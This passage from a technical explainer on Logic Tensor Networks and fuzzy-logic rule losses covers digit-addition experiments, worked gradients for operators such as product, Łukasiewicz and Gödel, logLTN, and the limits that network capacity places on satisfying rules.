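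Badreddine and colleagues note that a designer can give a formula φ a strength indirectly, by joining it with "and" to an extra symbol whose truth degree is w. The product t-norm then gives w × φ. They suggest that w could be learned in training, which would bring LTN closer to methods such as KENN that learn rule strengths from data. But a higher w raises the satisfaction, so training would push w towards 1 unless something else limited it.

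### From tensor networks to a general framework

The method's name comes from the 2016 version, in which every predicate had one particular form. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez computed the truth degree of a predicate for objects with combined feature vector v as

σ(uᵀ tanh(vᵀWv + Vv + B))

W is a tensor, or stack of matrices, that multiplies pairs of features together. V and B add a linear part, u combines the results, and σ is the sigmoid. Functions were linear, though according to the paper other families would also work.

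The early version also handled "there exists" differently, by replacing "everyone has a friend" with "x and f(x) are friends". Here f is a learned function that produces the features of a friend, who need not be anyone in the data. Each formula had an interval of acceptable truth degrees, and the loss added up the distances between the formulas' truth degrees and their intervals.

Serafini and Donadello (2017), in *Learning and Reasoning in Logic Tensor Networks*, revised Real Logic and applied it to images, using knowledge about which objects are parts of others. Their system beat the best existing method at classifying objects. Badreddine and colleagues published a framework in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2022 in which any differentiable function, including a deep image network, can ground a predicate. It also introduced the generalised means in their present form, typed objects, the two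 extra quantifiers, and operators slightly adjusted to keep gradients stable.

The first two versions of the software used Google's TensorFlow library. LTNtorch moved the method to PyTorch, where a classifier for dogs and cats takes about 25 lines of code. Rinaldi and Serafini (2026), in *sLTN*, extend the language to data with an internal order, such as the frames of a video. A designer can then write "if a digit is complete in one frame, it is complete in the next". "For all" can have one exponent over videos and a stricter one over the frames within each. Without ordered data, the new language reduces to the original. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, also from 2026, uses the two generalised means unchanged.

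### Learning digits from their sums

The best-known test of LTN is a task that Manhaeve and colleagues devised for DeepProbLog, their programming language. Each training example contains two images of handwritten digits and the sum of the two digits. Nobody labels the individual images. In LTN the task needs one formula:

∀Diag(x, y, n) ∃d₁, d₂ : d₁ + d₂ = n (digit(x, d₁) ∧ digit(y, d₂))

For every pair of images x and y with sum n, there are digits d₁ and d₂ that add up to n, such that x shows d₁ and y shows d₂. The diagonal quantifier matches each pair of images with its own sum, and the guard limits the search to digits that add up correctly. The digit predicate is a convolutional network, a type of network designed for images, with ten softmax outputs.

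Suppose the images show a 3 and an 8, so the sum is 11. Eight pairs of digits give 11, from (2, 9) to (9, 2). An untrained network gives every digit a score of about 0.1, so each pair has a truth degree of about 0.01 and the gradient is about the same for all eight. This example mainly lowers the scores for 0 and 1, which cannot be in a pair that sums to 11.

Other sums are more informative. If the sum is 0, both images show a 0, and if it is 18, both show a 9. Each case makes up about one example in a hundred. Once the network recognises zeros, a sum of 7 for a zero and an unknown image works almost like a label for the unknown image, because only the pair (0, 7) has a truth degree well above zero. The gradient therefore raises the score for 7. The network can learn the remaining digits in the same way. This works because only one way of assigning the ten digits to the images fits all the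 sums. Where several assignments fit, a network can settle on a wrong one, an error called a reasoning shortcut.

Even a perfect classifier can get a low satisfaction score here, because it gives a truth degree of 1 to only one of the eight digit pairs that sum to 11. On an example with that sum, the formula scores 0.125 with p = 1 for "there exists" and 0.71 with p = 6. Badreddine and colleagues raised the exponent p gradually from 1 to 6 during training, because using p = 2 from the start gave poor results.

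Their comparison network also uses convolutional layers but has no formula. It takes both images as input and assigns them to one of 19 possible sums, or 199 when each number has two digits, as if the sums were unrelated classes. The table shows the percentage of test additions each system got right.

| Task and number of training examples | Plain convolutional network | LTN | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
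| One-digit numbers, 30,000 | 95.95 | 98.04 | 97.20 |
| One-digit numbers, 3,000 | 70.59 | 93.49 | 92.18 |
| Two-digit numbers, 15,000 | 47.19 | 95.37 | 95.16 |
| Two-digit numbers, 1,500 | 2.07 | 88.21 | 87.21 |

The formula helps most when data are scarce or the number of possible sums is large. With 1,500 two-digit examples, the plain network does little better than always answering 99, the most common sum, which would be right about 1 per cent of the time. Without any labelled digits, LTN reached 98.04 per cent accuracy on pairs, which corresponds to roughly 99 per cent on single images if errors on the two images are independent and rarely cancel out.

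The figures for LTN and the plain network average the best 10 of 15 runs. Badreddine and colleagues chose this because about one LTN run in five got stuck in a local optimum at the start, a risk that anyone who trains the system only once also faces. Dropping a third of the runs removes more than the stuck ones, so the averages are somewhat too high. The DeepProbLog figures come from its own paper, so the gaps of about a point or less between it and LTN do not establish which is better. LTN's test steps took 2.4 times as long as the plain network's on one-digit numbers and 2.7 times as long on two-digit numbers.

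In *NeuPSL*, Pryor, Dickens and colleagues (2022) tested LTN with far less data, repeating only 40 to 80 distinct images across several sums. An image that appears in two sums has to fit both, which narrows down its digit. DeepProbLog and the researchers' own competing system, NeuPSL, improved as the repetition increased. LTN and a plain convolutional network gained the least. Pryor and colleagues attribute this to LTN and the convolutional network processing batches independently, so that neither uses what one sum implies for another.

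### When the rules contradict the facts

The other standard example has 14 people, labelled a to n, in two groups. The facts cover who smokes, who is friends with whom and, for the first group only, who has cancer. The rules are that smoking causes cancer, that smoking spreads between friends, that friendship is mutual, that nobody is their own friend, and that everyone has a friend. The people have no features, so LTN has to learn an embedding for each one.

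These rules contradict the facts. Persons f and g smoke but do not have cancer, and a smokes but has a friend, b, who does not smoke. No network of any size could satisfy every formula, so some loss must remain, and it is not evidence that the network is too weak.

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez ran the example twice in 2016, first with the facts alone and then with the rules added. Trained on the facts alone, the network fitted them almost perfectly. It gave person n, a smoker in the second group, a cancer score of 0.01, although the data did not include whether n had cancer. With the rules, the network predicted cancer for n and for another smoker in that group. The rules conflicted with the facts about f and g, whose cancer scores rose only from 0 to 0.19, and "smoking causes cancer" reached a satisfaction of 77 per cent.

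All the other rules scored above 90 per cent, including the rule that smoking spreads between friends, which the facts also contradict. Most pairs of people are not friends and satisfy that rule automatically, so its average score can be high even if it fails for pairs who are friends.

The later version by Badreddine and colleagues used embeddings of only five numbers. It set p = 6 for the rules that friendship is mutual and that nobody is their own friend, because these should have no exceptions, and p = 2 for the others. This time, the trained network only partly satisfied the rule that smoking spreads, since satisfying it better would have lowered the overall score. The network inferred cancer for the smokers in the second group and departed slightly from the given facts about f and g.

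One possible reason for the change is that the later knowledge base includes the cancer rule twice, as "smokers have cancer" and as "people without cancer do not smoke". The product arithmetic gives both the same truth degree, so the rule counts double in SatAgg without anyone setting a rule strength. The two versions of the example also differ in their t-norm, aggregators and embeddings, so we can't tell from them which change mattered.

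## What happens to the weights when a rule is violated?

A rule loss changes a network only through its gradient with respect to the weights. For the terrier photograph, which scores 0.8 for Dog and 0.3 for Animal, this gradient is simple enough to work out by hand.

### One step on the terrier

Suppose the photograph enters the network as the single number 1, and each output has one weight. Dog is σ(w₁) and Animal is σ(w₂), where σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) is the sigmoid. Weights of 1.386 and −0.847 give the scores 0.8 and 0.3. With d for Dog and a for Animal, the product form of "every dog is an animal" has the loss

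L = d(1 − a) = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes with the score, multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with the weight. A sigmoid with output s changes with its weight at the rate s(1 − s).

| | Dog | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss with respect to the score | 1 − a = 0.7 | −d = −0.8 |
| Slope of the score with respect to the weight | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
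| Slope of the loss with respect to the weight | 0.112 | −0.168 |
| Weight after a step with η = 1 | 1.274 | −0.679 |
| Score after the step | 0.781 | 0.336 |

The loss falls from 0.56 to about 0.52. Animal has risen, as it should, but Dog has fallen even though the photograph shows a dog. The rule fails only when Dog is high and Animal is low, so either raising Animal or lowering Dog reduces the loss.

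Repeating the step on this photograph alone makes the problem worse. Dog has dropped to 0.5 by the time Animal reaches about 0.81, and to 0.38 when Animal reaches 0.9. The network then satisfies the rule much better but no longer classifies the terrier as a dog.

A label can prevent this. If someone has labelled the photograph as a dog, the cross-entropy loss, −log d, adds a slope of −0.2 to the Dog weight; an unlabelled photograph has no such term. Together with the rule's 0.112, the total is −0.088, so Dog rises. With a rule strength of 2, the rule contributes 0.224, which outweighs the label, and Dog falls again.

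### The same step with other implications

The fuzzy implications defined in the first section give different slopes for the same photograph.

| Implication | Slope for the Dog weight | Slope for the Animal weight | Dog after the step | Animal after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, "not A or B" | 0.112 | −0.168 | 0.781 | 0.336 |
| Product, residuum | 0.075 | −0.263 | 0.788 | 0.358 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.160 | −0.210 | 0.773 | 0.346 |
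| Gödel, "not A or B" | 0 | −0.210 | 0.800 | 0.346 |
| Gödel, residuum | 0 | −0.210 | 0.800 | 0.346 |

The Łukasiewicz loss is d − a, so it pushes both scores equally hard until Animal catches up with Dog, and then stops.

The Gödel form max(1 − d, a) depends only on the larger of its two parts. For the terrier these are 0.2 and 0.3, so only the Animal score moves. If the Dog score had been 0.6, the parts would be 0.4 and 0.3, and only the Dog score would move. A tiny change in the Dog score across 0.7 therefore switches which output the rule corrects.

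The Gödel residuum never lowers the Dog score. This helps with the terrier but not with a teapot that scores 0.1 for Dog and 0 for Animal, because it raises the teapot's Animal score with a slope of 1. The product residuum is worse for the teapot, because its slope for Animal is 1 divided by the Dog score, or 10 here.

Every row of the table also contains the sigmoid factor s(1 − s), which is close to zero when the score is near 0 or 1. A photograph with Dog at 0.99 and Animal at 0.01 breaks the rule almost completely, with a product loss of 0.98, but the slopes for the two weights are only 0.0098 and −0.0098. The terrier breaks the rule less and gets slopes more than ten times as large. A network that is confidently wrong therefore learns very slowly from this form of the rule.

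### What shared layers do to other predictions

In the toy network, each output has its own weight, so the rule can affect only Dog and Animal. Real networks compute all their outputs from shared hidden layers. To show the effect of sharing, we can add one hidden unit with weight v = 1 between the input and the outputs, and a third output, Outdoors, with a weight of 2. For the terrier photograph, Outdoors scores 0.88.

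The slope of the rule loss with respect to v combines the contributions from both outputs:

0.112 × 1.386 + (−0.168) × (−0.847) = 0.298

The same step now also lowers v from 1 to 0.702. The rule loss falls further, to 0.44, because three weights have moved instead of two. But Outdoors, which the rule does not mention, drops from 0.88 to 0.80.

Every other photograph also passes through v, so its scores change too and may become more or less accurate. The loss on labelled examples corrects some of the errors this causes, but only for the outputs and photographs that the labels cover.

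### Vanishing, single-passing and exploding slopes

Van Krieken and colleagues analysed the slopes of many fuzzy operators. They say an operator has a vanishing derivative if its slope is zero over a whole interval of inputs, and is single-passing if at most one of its inputs has a non-zero slope at any given point.

The Łukasiewicz "and", max(0, a + b − 1), is flat whenever a + b is below 1, which covers half of all possible pairs. The flat region is much larger when "for all" is one long "and". With n inputs, the slope is non-zero only if the average input exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is true for 1/n! of the possible inputs, or one in 120 for five photographs and one in 3.6 million for ten. SBR avoids this by averaging over the photographs, which always leaves a slope.

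The Gödel operators, and any formulas built only from them, are single-passing, meaning that they pass a gradient to at most one input. If "for all" takes the minimum, only the photograph that breaks the rule most in a batch of 64 gets a gradient. That photograph may be a genuine exception, such as a raven painted red. The network still has to process the other 63, although they contribute nothing to the rule's gradient.

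Training with Gödel operators can also get stuck. Suppose A, B and C have truth degrees of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)". The formula has the truth degree of its weaker half, which at first is "A or B", so training raises A. Once A passes 0.5, the weaker half becomes "not A or C", and training lowers A again. The formula stays at about 0.5, although making A and C true would satisfy it completely. From random starting points, van Krieken and colleagues reached a full solution in 88.8 per cent of attempts.

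The product "and", a × b, has no flat regions, but its slope with respect to a is b, and vice versa. When a and b are both low, the conjunction is clearly false, yet both slopes are small. Long conjunctions make this worse. With 20 conditions at 0.8 each, the slope for any one of them is 0.8¹⁹, or about 0.014.

Exploding slopes grow without limit and make training unstable. The product residuum is one example, since 1/d grows as Dog approaches 0.

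### What the operators do in practice

Van Krieken and colleagues tested the operators on handwritten digits, with labels for only 1 per cent of the images. The network learned to recognise digits and to predict whether two images show the same digit. Rules such as "if x is a zero and x and y are the same, then y is a zero" connected the two tasks. Without rules, the network classified 95.18 per cent of the test digits correctly, give or take 0.2.

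The table shows accuracy in per cent. In each of the first two rows, all the operators come from one t-norm. In the other rows, only the named operator varies. The last row comes from a related task about pairs of digits that sum to 9.

| What varies | Product | Łukasiewicz | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with "not A or B" as the implication | 96.5 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Everything, with the residuum as the implication | 94.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
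| "For all" | 96.3 | 78.2 | 86.6 |
| Implication, "not A or B" | 96.3 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| Implication, residuum | 93.6 | 96.0 | 90.5 |
| "And" and "or" | 20.3 | 97.0 | 20.4 |

The product operators are the only complete set in the first row that clearly beats the network without rules, but the rule loss counted ten times as much for them as for the other two sets. The choice of "for all" operator matters a great deal. The product's entry of 96.3 uses the logarithm of the product, which turns a product over all cases into a sum.

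In the last row, the Łukasiewicz "and" does best despite its large flat regions, which seems to contradict the analysis. Van Krieken and colleagues explain that a flat region matters much less with two inputs than with a whole batch. The product "and" and "or" failed in this combination, but a set made up entirely of product operators reached 96.1 per cent on the same task. An operator's accuracy therefore depends on the other operators used with it.

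The experiment also shows that changes to a rule's conclusion are more informative than changes to its condition. With the product operators, only 8 per cent of the total slope went to conclusions, and the rest lowered conditions. The changes to conditions were in the right direction 99 per cent of the time, but random changes would have done about as well, because most pairs of images do not meet a rule's condition. The changes to conclusions were right 72 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for random changes.

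The Gödel residuum, which does not lower a rule's conditions, had the lowest accuracy of all the implications tested. The Łukasiewicz implication has the same slope for the conclusion but also lowers the conditions, and it scored 5.5 points higher.

The best result, 98.0 per cent, came from mixing operators from different logics and using both sets of rules. Van Krieken and colleagues note that the Ladder Network, a semi-supervised method without logic, had reached 98.9 per cent with 100 labelled images.

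### How LTN keeps its slopes usable

LTN uses the product operators with the generalised means, and Badreddine and colleagues identify the points where these still fail. The product "and" has zero slope when both inputs are exactly 0. The generalised mean for "for all" fails when every case is exactly true. Its slope is then a factor that grows without limit multiplied by one that shrinks to zero, and a computer that evaluates the two separately can't produce a valid number.

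Badreddine and colleagues fix this by keeping truth degrees slightly away from the values where gradients fail. Before an operation whose gradient fails at 0, LTN replaces a with (1 − ε)a + ε, where ε is a very small number. Before one whose gradient fails at 1, it replaces a with (1 − ε)a. If ε is 0.01 and both inputs to "and" are 0, the slope for each becomes about 0.01 instead of 0. With this change, "A and true" no longer has exactly the same truth degree as A, so the new "and" is not strictly a t-norm. They call the result stable product real logic and use it in all their examples.

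Raising p gradually addresses a different problem, with "there exists". The generalised mean gives each case a slope proportional to aᵖ⁻¹, where a is the case's truth degree. Suppose that, early in the digit-addition task, one pair of digits that adds up to 11 has a truth degree of 0.012 and another has 0.008. With p = 1 both get the same slope, with p = 2 the first gets 1.5 times as much, and with p = 6 it gets 7.6 times as much. A high p at the start therefore commits the network to whichever pair happened to get the highest truth degree from the random initial weights.

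LTN therefore raises p only as the scores become meaningful. Keeping p = 1 throughout also trained the digit classifier adequately, but the truth degree of "there exists" then does not indicate whether any case is true.

### Computing in logarithms

In *logLTN*, Badreddine and colleagues go further and compute every formula in logarithms. "And" becomes a sum and "for all" becomes an average. "Or" and "there exists" become a smooth version of the maximum, called LogMeanExp:

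(1/α) · log(1/n · Σᵢ exp(α xᵢ))

Here the xᵢ are logarithms of truth degrees, and a larger α brings the result closer to the true maximum.

Logarithms help because the slope of log s is 1/s, which cancels the part of the sigmoid factor that makes low scores hard to change. Written as "not a dog, or an animal" with α = 1, the rule gives weight slopes of 0.32 and −0.42 for the terrier, compared with 0.112 and −0.168 before. For the photograph with Dog at 0.99 and Animal at 0.01, which is the worst violation, the slopes grow in size from 0.0098 to 0.495 and now produce the largest correction.

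Working in logarithms makes "not" harder to compute. If the Dog output is 20 before the sigmoid, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the score to exactly 1, and the logarithm of "not a dog" becomes minus infinity. Badreddine and colleagues use the identity log(1 − σ(x)) = log σ(x) − x, which gives the correct value of −20. They also have to rewrite each formula so that "not" applies only to single predicates. This can lower the formula's truth degree but never raises it, so a network that satisfies the rewritten formula satisfies the original at least as well.

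The more common smooth maximum, LogSumExp, adds the terms without dividing by n, so the "or" of two statements that each have a truth degree of 0.9 has a truth degree of 1.8. In the experiments, the logarithm of the overall truth degree reached 5, a truth degree of about 150.

Badreddine and colleagues compared logLTN with earlier versions on three tasks. The first was to group 801 tumour samples into five clusters, scored by agreement with the known cancer types (1 is perfect). The second was two-digit addition with 1,500 examples. The third was to identify 59 types of object and object part in photographs, with labels for only 5 per cent of the training data. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent.

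| Version | Clustering | Two-digit addition | Object types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product operators, with a sum of logarithms for "for all" | 0.37 | 88.39 ± 0.97 | 53.40 |
| Stable product, p = 2 | 0.71 | 62.77 ± 37.16 | 1.90 |
| Stable product, p = 6 | 0.62 | 30.51 ± 34.19 | 34.53 |
| logLTN | 0.71 | 88.29 ± 0.78 | 55.54 |

No earlier version does well on all three tasks. On addition, logLTN only matches the product operators, but it does so in every run, whereas the large spread for the stable product suggests that some of its runs failed altogether. Replacing LogMeanExp with a true maximum reduced logLTN's accuracy on addition to 48.39 per cent, because a maximum passes gradient to only one of its inputs. The addition and object results average only five runs each, so small differences mean little.

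The accuracy of 1.90 per cent has a different cause. The knowledge base for that task has 57 rules but only three formulas for the labels, and with p = 2 the overall average treated the label formulas as outliers. The resulting network broke the rules least often of all because it put almost everything into types that barely appear in them.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) found that the product t-norm generally performed best among the fuzzy logics it tested. It also found that flat regions do less harm when the logic is in the loss, because the network's direct predictions still supply a learning signal. This applies less to unlabelled photographs, where the rule may be the only source of a slope.

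*Time to Reason* (2026) extends the comparison to rules about sequences, such as "this property holds at every step". These rules apply the t-norm once per step, so the Łukasiewicz version has zero slope for almost all long sequences, and the Gödel version corrects only one step at a time. The product version gives every step a non-zero slope and gave the best results, though the slope can still be very small in a long sequence, as with the 20 conditions above.

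Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, cite a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no "and" operator on real numbers can have all three of these desirable properties: "A and A" has the same value as A, the grouping of inputs does not affect the result, and raising any input always raises the result. The product lacks the first property and the Gödel minimum lacks the third. LTN's generalised mean has the first and third but lacks the second.

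They gave up the first property in their own logic, which, like logLTN, uses sums and a smooth maximum of logarithmic quantities. They tested it on the rule that a classifier must not change its answer when someone alters an image slightly. This rule covers every possible small change to an image, so it is much harder to satisfy than the dog rule. They then used a program that can prove whether the trained network obeys the rule. On handwritten digits, the proof succeeded for 46 per cent of test images with their logic (with a spread of 23 points) and for none with any of the four fuzzy logics, including the product. Even the best fuzzy operators can therefore leave a network far from strictly obeying a rule.

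### Several solutions, one gradient

When a rule allows more than one solution, better slopes do not determine which one training reaches. In LTN's "A or B" example, every run ended with A and B both true, because their truth degrees started equal and had equal slopes. Repeating the training from the same starting point would give the same result.

Other starting points lead to other solutions. If a starts at 0.6 and b at 0.2, small steps take a to 1 and leave b at about 0.31. The solution also depends on the operator. If both numbers start at 0, the Łukasiewicz "or" reaches full truth when each equals 0.5, and training stops there. With the Gödel "or", training raises only the larger number.

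The dog rule, "not a dog, or an animal", has the same form. For the terrier, the two parts start at nearly equal scores, 0.2 and 0.3, so the product form raises both. The slopes depend only on these scores, so they would be the same for a cat with the same two scores.

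## Why can a loss not teach a rule that the network is unable to represent?

Useful gradients help only if the network can represent a function that satisfies the rule. A rule loss only ranks the functions in the hypothesis space, so if all of them break the rule, training cannot find one that satisfies it. Daniele and Serafini based their 2020 criticism of SBR on this point. They support it with a drawing of a hypothesis space and one example, but it also has a short proof.

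### The smallest violation any weights can reach

Let V(θ) be the rule loss when the network weights are θ, and let r be the lowest value V can take over all weights. Training ends at some setting of the weights, so the final rule loss is at least r, whatever the rule strength, optimiser or length of training.

Raising the rule strength does move the network towards r. Let E(θ) be the loss on labelled examples, which is never negative. Let θ* be the weights that minimise E + λV, and let θ′ be weights that reach V = r. Because θ* has the lowest total,

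E(θ*) + λV(θ*) ≤ E(θ′) + λr

Dropping E(θ*) from the left side and dividing by λ gives

r ≤ V(θ*) ≤ r + E(θ′)/λ

As λ grows, the last term shrinks to zero, so giving the rule a very large weight produces a function that violates it as little as the function space allows, even if that function fits the labels poorly.

Suppose the one-weight network from the first section, with output w·x, is trained with the rule "the output is the square of the input", checked at the inputs 1 and 2. One labelled example gives the answer 9 for the input 3. The label agrees with the rule, but no value of w satisfies the rule at both inputs. The rule loss, (w − 1)² + (2w − 4)², is lowest at w = 1.8, where r = 0.8. The label loss is (3w − 9)².

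| Rule strength λ | Best w | Rule loss | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 8.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.57 | 3.78 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 0.97 | 9.31 |
| 100 | 1.82 | 0.80 | 12.51 |

Raising the strength from 10 to 100 lowers the rule loss by 0.17 but increases the label loss by 3.2. No strength takes the rule loss below 0.8. A network with output w·x² also has one weight, and it satisfies both the rule and the label exactly at w = 1.

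LTN has no λ, but the same limit applies to its satisfaction score.

### Exclusive-or without a hidden layer

Daniele and Serafini's example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network is a logistic regression, meaning a network with no hidden layer:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

The inputs are 0 or 1, and the rule requires y to equal the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂. Daniele and Serafini cite older work showing that this network cannot compute the exclusive-or. The proof uses four inequalities. The output counts as true when it exceeds 0.5, that is, when the sum inside σ is positive.

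| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b < 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

Adding the two conditions for a correct output of 1 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two for a correct output of 0 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No weights and bias satisfy both, so the network always gets at least one row wrong.

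The same network also has a ceiling on its LTN satisfaction. On each row, the rule has truth degree y if the correct output is 1 and 1 − y if it is 0. The error is 1 minus that truth degree. With the usual exponent p = 2, satisfaction over the four rows is

1 − √(¼ × the sum of the squared errors)

To find the ceiling, write each error as 1/(1 + q), where q is the odds that the row is right (its truth degree divided by its error). For a sigmoid output, the odds are:

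- exp(−b) for the row (0, 0)
- exp(−w₁ − w₂ − b) for (1, 1)
- exp(w₂ + b) for (0, 1)
- exp(w₁ + b) for (1, 0)

The exponents cancel, so the four odds multiply to 1. If the odds for (0, 0) and (1, 1) multiply to k, the other two multiply to 1/k.

For any positive q and s,

1/(1 + q)² + 1/(1 + s)² ≥ 1/(1 + qs)

because the left side minus the right side equals

[qs(q − s)² + (qs − 1)²] / [(1 + q)²(1 + s)²(1 + qs)]

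and this has no negative part. The squared errors for (0, 0) and (1, 1) therefore add up to at least 1/(1 + k), and those for (0, 1) and (1, 0) to at least k/(1 + k). The total is at least 1, so satisfaction is at most 1 − √¼ = 0.5.

The network reaches a satisfaction of 0.5 only when all four odds equal 1, which requires w₁ = w₂ = b = 0. Every output is then 0.5, so the network favours neither true nor false on any row. Setting w₁ = w₂ = 6 and b = −3 computes "or", which gets three of the four rows right, but the satisfaction is then 0.498, slightly lower than when all three parameters are zero.

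With p = 1, the plain average, the ranking reverses. The "or" network scores 0.71 and the all-zero network still scores 0.5. The squares of the four errors add up to at least 1, and an error between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the errors also add up to at least 1 and the ceiling is now 0.75. Which function violates a rule least therefore depends on how the loss combines the violations.

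### Two hidden units are enough

A hidden layer with two units removes the obstacle. One unit computes "or", the other computes "and", and the output is true when "or" holds without "and":

h₁ = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10)

h₂ = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30)

y = σ(20h₁ − 20h₂ − 10)

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ ("or") | h₂ ("and") | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00000 | 0.00005 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
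| 1, 1 | 1.00000 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

Satisfaction is now 0.99995 with p = 2, and larger weights bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The network has nine weights instead of three. SBR and LTN can both use these weights if training finds them.

Instead of adding a hidden layer, we can give the network the product x₁x₂ as a third input. Then σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 40x₁x₂ − 10) gives the right answer on every row. KENN attaches a layer built from the rule to the original three-weight network. All three remedies change the hypothesis space.

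### The rule and the data together

Exclusive-or is an unusually strict rule because it fixes the correct output for every input. The dog rule is much looser, because a network can satisfy it by scoring every photograph near 0 for Dog or near 1 for Animal.

This extends to any set of rules that concern only the outputs for a single photograph and can all be satisfied at once. The network can output the same satisfying combination of true and false for every photograph, using only an adjustable constant and a separate sigmoid for each output. For such rules, r is effectively 0 even in the smallest network, and Daniele and Serafini's argument, applied to the rules alone, excludes nothing.

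The argument becomes useful again once the labels count too. The relevant number is the smallest violation among the functions that also fit the labelled examples. Suppose each photograph is a single number x, and the network has no hidden layer:

Animal = σ(wx + b), Dog = σ(ux + c)

The photograph at x = 1 is labelled an animal (a cat), the one at x = 2 is labelled not an animal (a teapot), and the one at x = 3 is labelled a dog. The network can fit all three labels or satisfy the rule that every dog is an animal, but it cannot do both. Its Animal score is wx + b, so the cat requires w + b > 0 and the teapot requires 2w + b < 0, which means w must be negative. Then 3w + b is negative too, and the network scores the photograph at x = 3 as a dog but not an animal. The rule strength determines whether training violates a label or the rule. With a hidden layer, the Animal score could be high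 at 1, low at 2 and high again at 3, so the network could fit all the labels and satisfy the rule.

Some rule sets require a network with enough capacity even when there are no labels to fit. In the smoking example from LTN, the rules include "nobody is their own friend" and "everyone has a friend". If the Friends predicate has the same truth degree for every pair of people, a degree of 1 breaks the first rule and a degree of 0 breaks the second. To satisfy both, the network must be able to give different pairs different degrees.

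The capacity a network needs varies more than Daniele and Serafini's phrase "high capacity" suggests. It can be very low for a rule about classes, and it rises with the number of labelled examples that the network must fit at the same time.

### A bound that depends on the richness of the model

In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) look for the network with the lowest label loss among those whose rule losses stay below fixed limits. If no setting of the weights meets all the limits, they define the best achievable loss as infinite.

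A penalty with fixed strengths can fail even when a suitable network exists. A hypothesis space with only three functions is enough to show how.

| Function | Label loss | Rule loss | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the rule loss must be at most 0.5, B is the best function that meets this limit. But no rule strength λ gives B the lowest total loss. Below λ = 1 the minimum is A, which breaks the limit, and above λ = 1 it is C, which has a higher label loss than B.

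A richer space would help if, for example, it also contained a function whose predictions are the average of A's and C's. If both losses are convex in the predictions, this function's label loss and rule loss are each at most 0.5. It meets the limit, beats B, and has a total loss of at most 1 at λ = 1, so a penalty can select it.

Chamon and colleagues turn this observation into a bound. Their method treats the rule strengths as numbers to optimise, raising a strength while its rule exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. Let P be the lowest label loss that a network in the space can reach within the limits, and D the value that the method computes from the training data. With high probability,

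|P − D| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ)

The number ν measures how poor the hypothesis space is. Any average of functions in the space differs from some single network in the space by at most ν on average. M limits how fast the losses change when the predictions change. Δ depends on the sizes of the best rule strengths and grows when the rules are hard to satisfy. ζ is the error from having only a sample of the data.

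Wide neural networks can have a very small ν, because they can approximate any continuous function closely. Larger networks also tend to have a larger ζ, so they need more data before the bound tightens.

The theory assumes that some network in the space meets every limit with a margin of more than Mν, so it does not cover networks too weak to do this. Without such a network, the method has no sensible place to stop. In the earlier example with w·x, the lowest rule loss is 0.8. If the limit were 0.5, the rule loss would exceed it by at least 0.3 at every step, and the rule strength would rise forever.

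A close value of D also does not guarantee that the trained network obeys the rules. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) bounds how far the networks found in this way can violate their limits.

These results concern average rule losses, but a "for every x" rule applies to each photograph. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) study limits that must hold at almost every data point. They again find that richer models have a smaller gap, but the network must now closely approximate averages of functions at almost every point, not just on average.

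Boero and colleagues' experiment shows that a stricter requirement can improve a fixed model's results on some data and worsen them on other data. They trained the model to predict whether a team of AI agents would solve programming problems from a large collection and a much smaller one. Ordinary training did worse on the smaller collection. They then limited the loss on each example, with a cap on how strongly each limit was enforced. Loss on the smaller collection fell by 11.2 per cent and accuracy rose by 10.0 per cent. On the larger one, loss rose by 41.1 per cent and accuracy fell by 0.7 per cent. They interpret the change as capacity moving from easy examples to hard ones. This is plausible, but they did not vary the size of the model to test it.

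### Facts that never reach the network

Adding weights does not help a network represent a rule if its input lacks the facts the rule refers to. Daniele and Serafini's tests use Citeseer, a collection of research papers linked by citations, and the rule that a paper shares its topic with the papers it cites. Their basic network receives 3,703 numbers for each paper, each showing whether a particular dictionary word occurs in it, but does not receive the citations. Two papers with the same dictionary words therefore get the same topic scores, however many layers the network has.

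The resulting violation can be calculated. Take a group of papers with identical words, of which 60 per cent cite a machine-learning paper and 40 per cent cite a database paper. Assume that the network classifies the cited papers correctly, and that these are the only two topics. A softmax gives the papers in the group a score of m for machine learning and 1 − m for databases. With the product form of the rule, a paper that cites machine learning has a penalty of 1 − m, and one that cites databases has a penalty of m. The average is

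0.6(1 − m) + 0.4m = 0.6 − 0.2m

This has a minimum of 0.4 at m = 1, so r = 0.4 for this group in a network of any size. The result depends on the softmax, because separate sigmoids could avoid the penalty by scoring both topics 0.

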